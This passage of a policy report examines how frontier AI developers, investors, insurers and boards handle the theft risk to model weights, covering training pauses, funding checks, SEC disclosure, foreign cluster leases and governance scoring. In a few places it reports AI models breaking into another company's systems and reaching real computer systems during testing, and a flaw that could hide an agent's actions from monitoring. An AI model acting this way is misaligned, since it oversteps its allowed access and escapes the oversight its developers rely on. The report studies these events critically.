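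The pauses partly support OpenAI's reply. OpenAI stopped training twice, held back its largest run and moved engineers away from its products, so it was able to slow down. It says the August measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic accepted a longer delay in the same year. If DePue meant that competition makes such delays impossible, his claim is too strong.

The evidence better fits a weaker version of his claim, that companies slow down after an incident or when they expect one, but seldom because an employee has warned them. OpenAI refused an inexpensive request for better monitoring in the spring or early summer, then spent far more after its models had broken into another company. Theft puts even less pressure on managers because it may go unnoticed. Unlike the Hugging Face incident, the copying of a weights file does not lead to a public apology or a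 Senate investigation.

The pauses were also short. They lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI was releasing new models again by November. A company that is months ahead of its rivals can pause that long and keep its lead, so the pauses do not show that it would accept the year of disruption that serious protection against states might require.

Most of these records come from the companies, which have reasons to make them look good. OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage while arguing for common safety standards, and that argument is more persuasive if the disadvantage was large. It has not published a figure. It also decided for itself when its repairs were good enough to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's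 internal systems in a pilot review, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Emails between employees and executives are in some ways better evidence than announcements, because nobody wrote them for the public. But the public has seen only the ones that unhappy employees chose to show to journalists. Managers may have accepted many other requests for more security without anyone reporting it.

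Both companies now say they would find it easier to slow down if their rivals had to do so too, as economic models of a race predict. OpenAI argues that common standards would stop a careful developer from losing ground to a careless one. Amodei has proposed that every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a more powerful model to build the next generation. But a private agreement to wait carries legal risks. TechSpot reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development has helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

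## Investment records: security in funding, data-centre deals and share offerings

Investors pay part of the cost when a developer delays a model to improve its security, and they may lose much of their stake if somebody steals the asset that made the company valuable. Because the company wants their money, they can insist on measures that a security manager can only request.

### What to ask before funding a start-up

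Two British agencies, NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), publish advice for young technology companies and their backers under the name Secure Innovation. In the founders' guide, NPSA's *Secure Innovation*, they recommend making one board member responsible for security so that it is "factored into your business decisions from the start". The investors' version, NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors*, consists largely of questions to put to a company before investing:

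- Does the board discuss security, and does one senior person answer for it?
- Has the company identified its most valuable assets, and do its safeguards centre on them?
- Do security risks appear in the same register as its other business risks?
- Does it check investors, suppliers and collaborators, and share only what they need?
- Does it screen recruits and train all its staff?
- Has it tested a plan for dealing with an incident?

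A poor answer needn't end the talks, since the investor can write security requirements into the funding agreement, as NPSA suggests. An investor putting £5 million into a start-up might, for example, pay £4 million at once and the rest after an outside reviewer confirms that only named engineers can open the source code. The founders then have a reason to do the work before a product launch takes up their time.

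Investors should keep asking about security for as long as they hold a stake. If the company expands abroad, they should ask about staff travel, export licences and local laws that let a foreign government read data stored in its territory. Once the company has more staff than the founders know personally, investors should ask whether access depends on a person's role.

Start-ups often can't afford a consultant to check their security. The UK government is paying part of the cost of reviews by approved specialists for up to 500 eligible early-stage companies in a year, according to the *Guidance* published by its National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF).

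### Checking the other investors

A company's other backers can affect who will buy from it or invest in it later. NPSA recommends looking at a co-investor's reputation, the source of its money, the laws it has to obey, whether any country has put it on a restricted list, and any unexpected commercial, political or military ties.

NPSA asked in an earlier booklet whether overseas investors came from a country hostile to Britain or with different democratic values. It now asks more broadly about "high-risk investors". The broader question is better because a hostile buyer can hide behind a respectable domestic fund.

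A deal can harm a company before the buyer owns anything, as happened to Smiths (Harlow), a British precision engineering company. In October 2017 it agreed an £8 million deal with a Chinese firm, Future Aerospace. After receiving £3 million, Smiths shared sensitive technical details and agreed to train the buyer's engineers. Future Aerospace later withdrew, citing trouble getting approval in China, and never paid the rest. Smiths reportedly also lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its Chinese links, and by February 2020 it was facing administration.

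Smiths accused the buyer of theft, but had handed over much of the information itself. It could have withheld the sensitive details until the approvals and the money had come through. An AI start-up faces the same temptation to share too early when a possible investor asks how its training method works, but it can usually demonstrate the results without explaining the method.

The case for Secure Innovation rests mostly on stories like this one, which the agencies chose because something went wrong. These cases don't show how often start-ups lose secrets through investors. Still, the checks are cheap, and a bad shareholder is hard to remove. A start-up that expects to need SL4 one day should vet its first backers now, since they may still own shares by then.

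### Foreign-investment screening

In Britain, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires investors to notify the government and get clearance before making certain acquisitions in 17 areas of the economy, including AI. The requirement typically applies when their stake would pass 25% of a company's shares or votes. A notifiable deal completed without clearance is legally void. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) points out that this applies to British investors too. The government can also call in deals outside the mandatory list for review.

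For a start-up, this is mainly a timing problem. The initial review can take 30 working days, and a deeper one takes months longer. A company with two months of cash left therefore can't rely on an investment that needs clearance.

The American system depends less on the size of the stake. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. It can also review a small stake in a company that handles critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. The parties to some deals must notify CFIUS at least 30 days before completion. CFIUS can demand conditions, such as keeping the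 investor away from source code, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

A deal in which a foreign fund buys 3% of an AI developer and receives only financial reports may fall outside the system. If the developer then invites the fund's technical adviser to a briefing on unreleased research, that access may bring the deal back in. So the developer needs to tell its researchers what each investor is allowed to know.

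Neither system measures how well a company protects itself, and owning shares is only one way to get access to its secrets. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through Anthropic's share-offering document in detail, Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes. But both also run data centres for Claude, so their cloud contracts matter far more to the security of the weights than their lack of voting rights.

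### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe its business and risks in a registration statement called an S-1. Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October, included 93 pages of risks.

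Several of the risks Anthropic disclosed involve theft. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned of unauthorised access to its models, other intellectual property, financial information and users' personal data. It named states, state-sponsored groups and insiders as possible attackers. It also warned that somebody might take a job at Anthropic under a false identity to reach its secrets, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share them.

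Anthropic also described its reliance on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing. Major cloud providers sell AI models that compete with Claude, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic worried about suppliers favouring their own products in pricing or access to computing. Anthropic also depends heavily on chips made in Taiwan. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that if the company lost a large computing site, its other sites might not be able to make up for it.

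In the most informative security disclosure, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports the company's warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic also disclosed for the first time that an outside testing partner's mistake had let four models reach real computer systems, and that it then suspended some cyber security tests.

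Amodei gave more detail after Anthropic listed, when he announced that it was postponing training from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar ones. It was also replacing suppliers' software with its own. Cathedral had got in through suppliers' software that autumn, so replacing it is a sensible use of the delay, though software written in a hurry also has flaws.

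### What a risk statement is for

Companies list risks because the law requires it and doing so protects them. Buyers of newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement misstated or left out something important. If Anthropic has warned that a state might steal its models and one then does, shareholders will find it harder to argue that the company hid the danger.

A company therefore has good reason to list almost everything. Anthropic's 93 pages compare with 38 for SpaceX, according to KSAT, but that doesn't mean Anthropic is two and a half times as risky. A developer at SL4 and one at SL1 could both truthfully write that state attackers might steal their weights. The regulator doesn't check the substance either, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulatory body has judged whether the document is accurate or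 adequate.

The wording of a company's cyber risk disclosures matters more after a security incident. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC said Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew intruders had taken gigabytes of its data.

Some evidence suggests that risk statements contain useful information when analysed in bulk. In *Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), Florackis, Louca, Michaely and Weber compared the risk statements of American companies that hackers had attacked with those of other companies. They scored every listed company on how closely its wording resembled that of the victims, and the scores helped to predict later attacks. But a company may score highly because it is an attractive target, even if its defences are excellent.

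Investors can learn more about Anthropic's defences from the month-long delay than from the warnings, because the delay cost money and Anthropic would be liable for inventing it. The delay suggests that managers took theft seriously enough to disrupt a product schedule, and that they thought the earlier protection was inadequate for the new model. Investors still don't know how good the current protection is.

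### What a listed company must disclose

SEC rules adopted in 2023 require a listed company to describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages important cyber risks. It must say whether it uses outside assessors, whether it has a process for risks from its suppliers, how the board oversees the subject, and which managers are responsible and what expertise they have. The rules don't set a minimum level of security, so a company with a weak programme can comply by describing it honestly, though few boards would want to publish that description.

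The SEC also requires a company to report a cyber security incident publicly on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US attorney general can postpone the report if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

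Suppose a listed developer finds signs of an intrusion on a Monday, establishes on Thursday that somebody copied its newest weights, and decides on Friday that the theft is material. It has to report the theft by the following Thursday. To meet that deadline, it needs somebody with the authority to decide whether a theft is material, and logs that show what data left its systems. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so the developer also needs its cloud suppliers to report break-ins quickly.

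When a hacker stole details from OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, OpenAI was a private company and could keep quiet about it without breaking these rules. A listed company might also have kept quiet if it judged the theft immaterial to investors. If a theft cost Anthropic $1 billion, the loss would be less than 0.1% of its value at listing, even if the thief could do far greater harm to other people. But the SEC expects companies to consider reputational damage as well as the direct cost, which makes a theft of model weights harder to dismiss.

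The four-day rule also covers only events on or through a company's information systems. It applies to an engineer who uploads files, but probably not to one who passes on a research method in conversation. Companies also can't disclose a theft that nobody notices.

### Renting a cluster in another country

A hypothetical US developer can rent a large computing cluster from a cloud company abroad for $300 million a month over three years. A similar cluster at home would cost $340 million a month, so renting abroad saves $480 million a year. The figures in this example are invented, except where they come from a named contract.

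CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American businesses, not leases that American companies sign abroad. The developer therefore has to do its own checks on the owner, including who has invested in it and which government can give it orders.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's disclosure quoted in Willison (2026). The companies later enlarged the agreement to as much as $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX was training its own Grok model at one of the same sites, and it is also one of Anthropic's large customers. A developer in that position has to protect its model weights from its computing provider as well as from outsiders.

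The developer should therefore use confidential computing and keep the encryption keys on its own machines in its home country. The host government can order the building's owner to let it in, but the owner won't have the keys to hand over.

The owner's technicians will need to enter for repairs. The developer can ask for an agreed list of names, its own representative at every visit, and entry records sent directly to it. Police with a warrant will be able to enter regardless of the contract. The contract should require the owner to tell the developer about such a visit immediately, if the law allows, so that the developer can decide whether to keep its most valuable model there.

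Screening the owner's staff is harder, because the developer doesn't employ them and may have no legal right to see their records. The developer can set a screening standard in the contract, have an independent firm check that the owner follows it, and reserve the right to refuse individuals. If the host government is a likely attacker, the developer should assume some staff will have to cooperate with it, and limit what any of them can do alone.

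The developer could require the owner to call within 24 hours of any suspected break-in, even an unconfirmed one, and to give it access to the original logs. The developer would then have time to investigate and meet its own reporting deadline. Some countries can forbid a company to reveal a government's demand for access, so the owner's silence does not prove that nothing has happened.

The contract also determines who pays for a breach. Cloud companies usually limit their liability. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement caps it at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months, though customers of this size negotiate their own terms. Under a similar cap, the owner would owe at most $3.6 billion. If the theft of its newest weights cost the developer $10 billion, the developer would bear at least $6.4 billion, and more if the owner couldn't pay. The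 calculation below leaves out compensation because the developer would first have to prove that the owner was at fault.

Suppose the annual chance of theft is 1% at home and 6% abroad on the owner's normal terms. The stricter terms cost $60 million a year and reduce the chance abroad to 3%. Losing an older model would cost only $200 million.

| What the developer runs abroad | Saving on rent | Cost of strict terms | Extra expected loss from theft | Net result a year |
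|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model, normal terms | $480 million | None | $500 million | −$20 million |
| Newest model, strict terms | $480 million | $60 million | $200 million | +$220 million |
| Older model, normal terms | $480 million | None | $10 million | +$470 million |

The best choice is to run older models abroad and keep the newest at home, if the developer has enough work for the older models to fill the cluster. If it doesn't, the strict terms make the deal worthwhile for the company, though perhaps not for everyone else. If we include $40 billion of harm to other people, as in the earlier externality example, the extra expected loss under the strict terms rises from $200 million to $1 billion, and the deal does more harm than good.

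The developer can also use this to set a limit before negotiations start. Even with strict terms, it should not run its newest model abroad if it thinks the site would add more than 4.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft, or about 0.8 points if it counts the harm to others. It should also decline if the owner won't let it control the keys or inspect the site, since it would then have no good way to estimate the risk.

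Leaving later can be expensive. With a 90-day notice clause like SpaceX's, the developer would owe about $900 million in rent while it moved out. If it couldn't cancel the contract, a security breach after one year would leave it owing $7.2 billion for a building it no longer trusted. Most of Anthropic's computing agreements can't be cancelled. Mowshowitz cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion however much computing it uses. A developer signing such a deal should negotiate the right to leave without further payment if there is a serious security breach, the owner refuses an inspection or the owner is sold to an unacceptable buyer.

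Ending a data-centre lease takes time, but a developer that loses confidence in the site can protect its model the same day by shutting down its machines there and no longer sending keys. It then needs another site, as it would if the owner gave notice. If it has no equally secure second site, it may end up moving its weights in a hurry to a less secure one.

Outside investors can rarely read these clauses. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes how SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement itself instead of only summarising it. A company can normally keep an ordinary business contract private unless its business depends substantially on that contract. The Anthropic contract was worth about $15 billion a year to SpaceX, whose total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. The price and notice period are public, but investors can't tell from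 them who controls access.

### Do share prices reflect security?

Share prices usually fall a little after a company discloses a breach. A 2018 Council of Economic Advisers report studied 290 incidents at 186 companies and found an average fall of about 0.8% of market value over seven days. The average loss was $498 million, but the median was only $15 million, so a few large losses account for much of the total. An earlier study of internet security breaches, by Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), found a larger fall of 2.1% within two days.

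Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) found that share prices fell significantly after breaches in which somebody gained access to confidential information, but not after other breaches. If these results applied to AI, investors would react more to stolen model weights than to an interrupted service.

Security breaches have also lowered the price of acquisitions. In 2017 Verizon cut its price for Yahoo's internet business by $350 million, or about 7%, after Yahoo disclosed two very large thefts of user data.

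In the Secure Innovation guides, NPSA describes what may be the closest case to a theft of model weights. A Chinese wind-turbine maker recruited an employee of an American supplier to copy the source code for its control system. The supplier lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs. But the turbine maker had been the supplier's biggest customer and had stopped accepting deliveries, so the theft caused only part of that loss.

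There is almost no share-price data that shows how security affects AI developers. Large listed companies such as Google train frontier models, but many other things affect their share prices, so the effect of AI security is hard to isolate. Anthropic had been listed for just over two weeks by early December. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8%, at $99, around the time the company announced the postponement to January.

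The 8% rise isn't good evidence that investors rewarded better security. For a company worth about $1.5 trillion, it amounts to roughly $120 billion, while six weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate is less than $8 billion. Other news, or ordinary volatility in a newly listed share, probably explains most of the rise. The delay didn't cause an obvious collapse in the share price, which is mildly encouraging for a manager who wants to propose another delay.

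Share prices would be an incomplete guide even with years of data. They can react only to breaches that become public, and they reflect harm to other people only if the company is likely to pay for it.

### What insurers cover

An insurer that charged careful companies less would give them a reason to improve their security every year, but many insurers have set prices much more crudely. Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and Jones (2019) examined cyber insurance policies filed with American state regulators and found that some insurers charged a flat rate and others priced by a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas took account of the customer's security controls. Insurers became stricter after the wave of ransomware attacks that followed, and many now require basic measures such as multifactor login. Meeting those requirements does little to show whether a developer could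 stop a foreign intelligence service.

Cyber policies also tend to be a poor fit for a company whose main asset is a model. They typically cover investigators, lawyers, customer notifications and income lost while systems are down, but exclude the value of stolen trade secrets. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The theft of one company's weights probably wouldn't qualify, but a developer that suspects a state would need to check its policy's wording to be sure.

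Insurers have begun to exclude harm that AI causes. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability cover. These exclusions mostly concern claims such as a defamatory answer or bad advice from a chatbot, but they could also matter if someone stole a model and victims of its misuse sued the developer.

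Anthropic warned in its S-1 that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the $10 billion loss in the cluster example.

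Without a record of past thefts, an insurer cannot estimate the chance that model weights will be stolen any better than the developer can. It could still ask which attackers the developer's defences are meant to stop, and charge a company at SL3 less than one at SL1. No insurer has published prices for covering model weights on this basis.

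## Studies of company governance: who decides and who can stop a project

An investor can make security a condition of funding, but someone inside the company still has to turn down a customer or delay a launch when the company doesn't meet the condition. If the company hasn't chosen that person in advance, whoever runs the launch will probably decide.

### The parts of a working arrangement

One member of the board should answer for security. That member needn't be a security expert but must know which risks the company has accepted. The chief information security officer (CISO) should be able to speak to that member without other managers present. Otherwise those managers decide which warnings the board hears. The CISO also needs a separate budget, because a product team has little reason to pay for controls that slow it down.

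The company keeps one risk register for cyber, physical and personnel security, and the board sets a limit on the risk it will accept. A usable limit contains a number or a clear condition, such as "no new deal may add more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of losing our newest model". In 2023 the UK government advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause if their safeguards weren't ready.

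Each product or spending proposal includes a written security assessment, so the person approving it sees the risk next to the expected revenue. OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which it prepares for its more dangerous models, is a good template. In it, staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, and describe how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak. Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. This is worth copying because managers then know when to reopen a decision.

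Somebody on duty must be able to stop work without first finding an executive. OpenAI gives this power to the safety, security and research teams that receive its most serious alerts, but those teams may decide not to use it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a security test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The break-in at Hugging Face happened the following month.

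If a team can't meet a rule in time, it needs a recorded exception with a reason, a named approver, temporary protections and an end date. Internal auditors later check whether people did what they agreed to. The auditors are employees, but they report to the board, not to the CISO or the product team.

### One partner's request, from proposal to audit

Suppose a drug company wants 400 of its scientists to use a frontier developer's unreleased model. It asks to run the model in its own building, because its research data is confidential. The developer's product manager expects a profit of $150 million a year and hopes to start on 1 March. (The companies and all the figures are invented.)

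The manager's security assessment has to mention that a copy of the weights would leave the developer's servers. Three reviewers then examine the plan. The cyber reviewer is satisfied with the encryption. The physical reviewer visits the building and finds that a maintenance contractor has a key to the server room. The personnel reviewer learns that the drug company doesn't screen its contractors.

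The last two findings might each look like a moderate problem if they were recorded in separate registers. A single register lets the CISO see that an unscreened person could be alone with the machine holding the weights. The reviewers estimate a 3% yearly chance of losing $10 billion, as in the earlier example of a customer's building. The expected loss is $300 million a year, twice the profit.

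The board's limit is half a percentage point, so no manager can approve the deal. The CISO suggests keeping the weights on the developer's servers and letting the scientists use the model over a private connection, with confidential computing to protect their data. The developer would check each scientist's identity, limit how many requests an account can make and admit users in stages. OpenAI lists all three measures as possible ways to support access for trusted users.

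The new plan adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft, an expected loss of $20 million, and costs $12 million a year to run. The drug company will pay less because its data has to leave the building, which cuts the profit before those two costs to $110 million. The developer still gains $78 million a year, whereas the original plan would have left it $150 million worse off. The new plan also delays the start by six weeks.

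| Person | What they see | What they decide | What they sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The partner's needs and the likely profit | What to propose | The proposal and its security assessment |
| Three security reviewers | The partner's systems, building and staff checks | How likely a theft is | A joint entry in the risk register |
| CISO | All the findings together | Whether the risk is within the board's limit | The finished assessment |
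| Head of product | The profit, the cost of safeguards and the remaining risk | Whether the deal is still worth having | Acceptance of the remaining risk |
| Chief executive | The proposal and any disagreement about it | Whether to go ahead | The approval |
| Board member for security | Every approval that involves an unreleased model | Whether the full board should look at it | A note that they have read it |
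| Engineer on duty | Live alerts | Whether to suspend access | The incident log |
| Internal auditor | Accounts, logs and signed records | Whether people kept to the approval | A report to the board |

The head of product accepts the risk because the product department gains from the deal. If the CISO accepted it, the product department would earn the revenue without being blamed if something went wrong.

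The drug company still wants to begin on 1 March, before the developer has finished a penetration test of the new connection. The CISO and the head of product sign an exception that lets 30 named scientists use the connection with practice data until 12 April.

In May the engineer on duty sees one account sending thousands of questions overnight, as a thief might do to reconstruct a model from its answers. The engineer suspends the partner's access at once. Restoring access requires signatures from both the CISO and the head of product, so stopping is easier than restarting. The cause turns out to be a scientist's badly written program, and access returns nine hours later. The developer should thank the engineer anyway, because an engineer who gets into trouble over a false alarm will hesitate next time.

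Four months later, an auditor checks 40 accounts and finds that three belong to people who have left the drug company. Somebody also let the 30 early users continue for a week after the exception expired. Neither lapse led to a theft, and without the audit the board would probably never have heard of either.

Some requests need less review than this. If the drug company later wants ten more accounts on the same terms, a manager should be able to approve them the same day. If every small change has to go through eight people, staff will soon start avoiding the process.

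### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

**Anthropic** has an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and release decisions and making sure the safety work had enough resources. The chief executive and the officer received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, made the decision, and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

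Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and gave it the power to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. Under the 2025 policy, the Trust saw the reports before a release but could not veto the release, so its main influence was through the directors it chose. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

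In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan understood the models and had the standing to stop a project, but he was also one of the people with the most reason to want the next model finished. When Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it explained at length why it had softened its promise to pause.

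At **OpenAI**, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The rules on these decisions do not mention the CISO, though the newer framework names the CISO as one of several officers who may propose changes to the framework itself.

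The committee has more power than the advisory group and can halt the release of a model. It belongs to the board of the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a promise that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. This is the best public evidence that an oversight body at a frontier developer can slow a release, though Kolter did not say which models were delayed or whether theft was among the committee's concerns.

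Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Without staff, the committee would depend on the company's managers to tell it what is going wrong. In September 2026 every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board, but had not yet done so.

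**Google DeepMind** has published the least. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An earlier version, from February 2025, gave three councils as examples, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, but did not explain which would prevail if they disagreed. Google may have clear rules internally, but outsiders can't tell from the framework who could overrule an executive who wanted to release a model.

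| | Anthropic, 2025 policy | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Staff and outside experts, when asked | Safety Advisory Group | Not public |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Unnamed governance bodies |
| Who can overrule them | The board, under its ordinary powers | Safety and Security Committee | Not public |

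### OpenAI's reorganisation of its preparedness staff

OpenAI's preparedness staff do the assessments that trigger its stricter security requirements. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead the technical side of the *Preparedness Framework*, including threat models, tests and thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team.

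In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. The company said it was streamlining before a share offering, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams.

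OpenAI denies disbanding the preparedness team. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the research leaders for cyber security, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that separate people now lead on these subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Engadget called the changes staff cuts, but Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

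There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's arrangement, since a biologist can judge a biological test better than a generalist can. The risk is that nobody will compare results across subjects. Suppose the cyber lead decides that a model falls just short of the cyber threshold, and the self-improvement lead decides that the same model falls just short of the self-improvement threshold. Each might see no need for extra security, although a model close to two thresholds is a very attractive target for theft. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would have to notice that the model was close to both.

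Outsiders also can't easily tell who is in charge. In September, Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described Amelia Glaese as the vice president overseeing OpenAI's safety work and Jain as overseeing safety. They may divide the work clearly, but a partner or investor would want to know which of them can refuse a release.

### A review before employees use a model

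Many companies hold a safety review only when a product is nearly ready for customers. A frontier developer needs one earlier, because its staff may use a model for months before the public can. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could use an internal model, perhaps a test version without the usual guardrails, to steal weights or launch a cyberattack.

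OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated environments. In the second, employees use it for practical work, and in the third, outsiders get access. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the protections as a whole are enough for what the model can do and what it will be able to access.

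Each stage creates different security problems. Isolation protects the company well in the first stage, when few people need the model. Once thousands of employees use it for work, it may be able to read their documents and run code on company systems, so a stolen employee login becomes more valuable to an attacker. A review at this point can lead the company to narrow access for some departments or delay it for contractors.

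OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board's committee. It would be better to make that review compulsory for models that have reached the Critical threshold, because otherwise the people who want to use a model may also decide whether anyone senior has to examine it.

### Scoring twelve companies' promises

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the study by Stelling and colleagues in December 2025. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of which they took from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

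A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partial coverage with few details, 50% for a moderate account with important gaps, and 75% or more for a detailed one. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than tentative wording ("we may"). The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by importance and averaged the four group scores. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for an overall score of 34%.

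That was the highest score. OpenAI was just behind at 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the lowest was Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%. Scores for particular governance practices varied much more:

| Practice | Result across the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Clear rules for approving development and release | Ten scored 50% or more |
| A risk committee of managers | Median 0%; only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored above 25% |
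| An executive risk officer | Median 0%; only Anthropic scored above 25% |
| Internal audit | Seven scored 0%; the highest was Microsoft at 50% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver scored 90%; nine scored 10% or less |

Most companies have therefore written down how they make release decisions, but few have assigned anyone independent to challenge those decisions or check them afterwards. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a limit, the CISO in the partner example could only have argued that 3% was too high.

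A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. This was the widest gap in any of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance methods that banks and airlines already use, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, governance should be one of the easier things to improve, because steps such as appointing an auditor don't require new research.

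The scores are based on companies' documents rather than their practice. Amazon and Meta have internal audit departments, like most large listed companies, but both scored 0% on internal audit because their frameworks don't give those departments a role. A company can also score well on promises it doesn't keep. xAI had committed to share its test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, which is a public summary of a model's tests.

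The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could get credit for hiring an incompetent outside auditor. They also had to judge where "partly" ends and "moderately" begins. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The full reasoning behind all 780 scores is public, so readers can check G42's.

Most of the study's criteria concern catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and only some cover the protection of weights. A buyer who wants to know whether a company could prevent theft would learn more from a recent penetration test than from the company's overall score. The study is more useful for finding questions to ask, such as who can overrule the chief executive, and for noticing when a company quietly weakens a commitment by changing "will" to "may".

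### What surveys of boards and experts add

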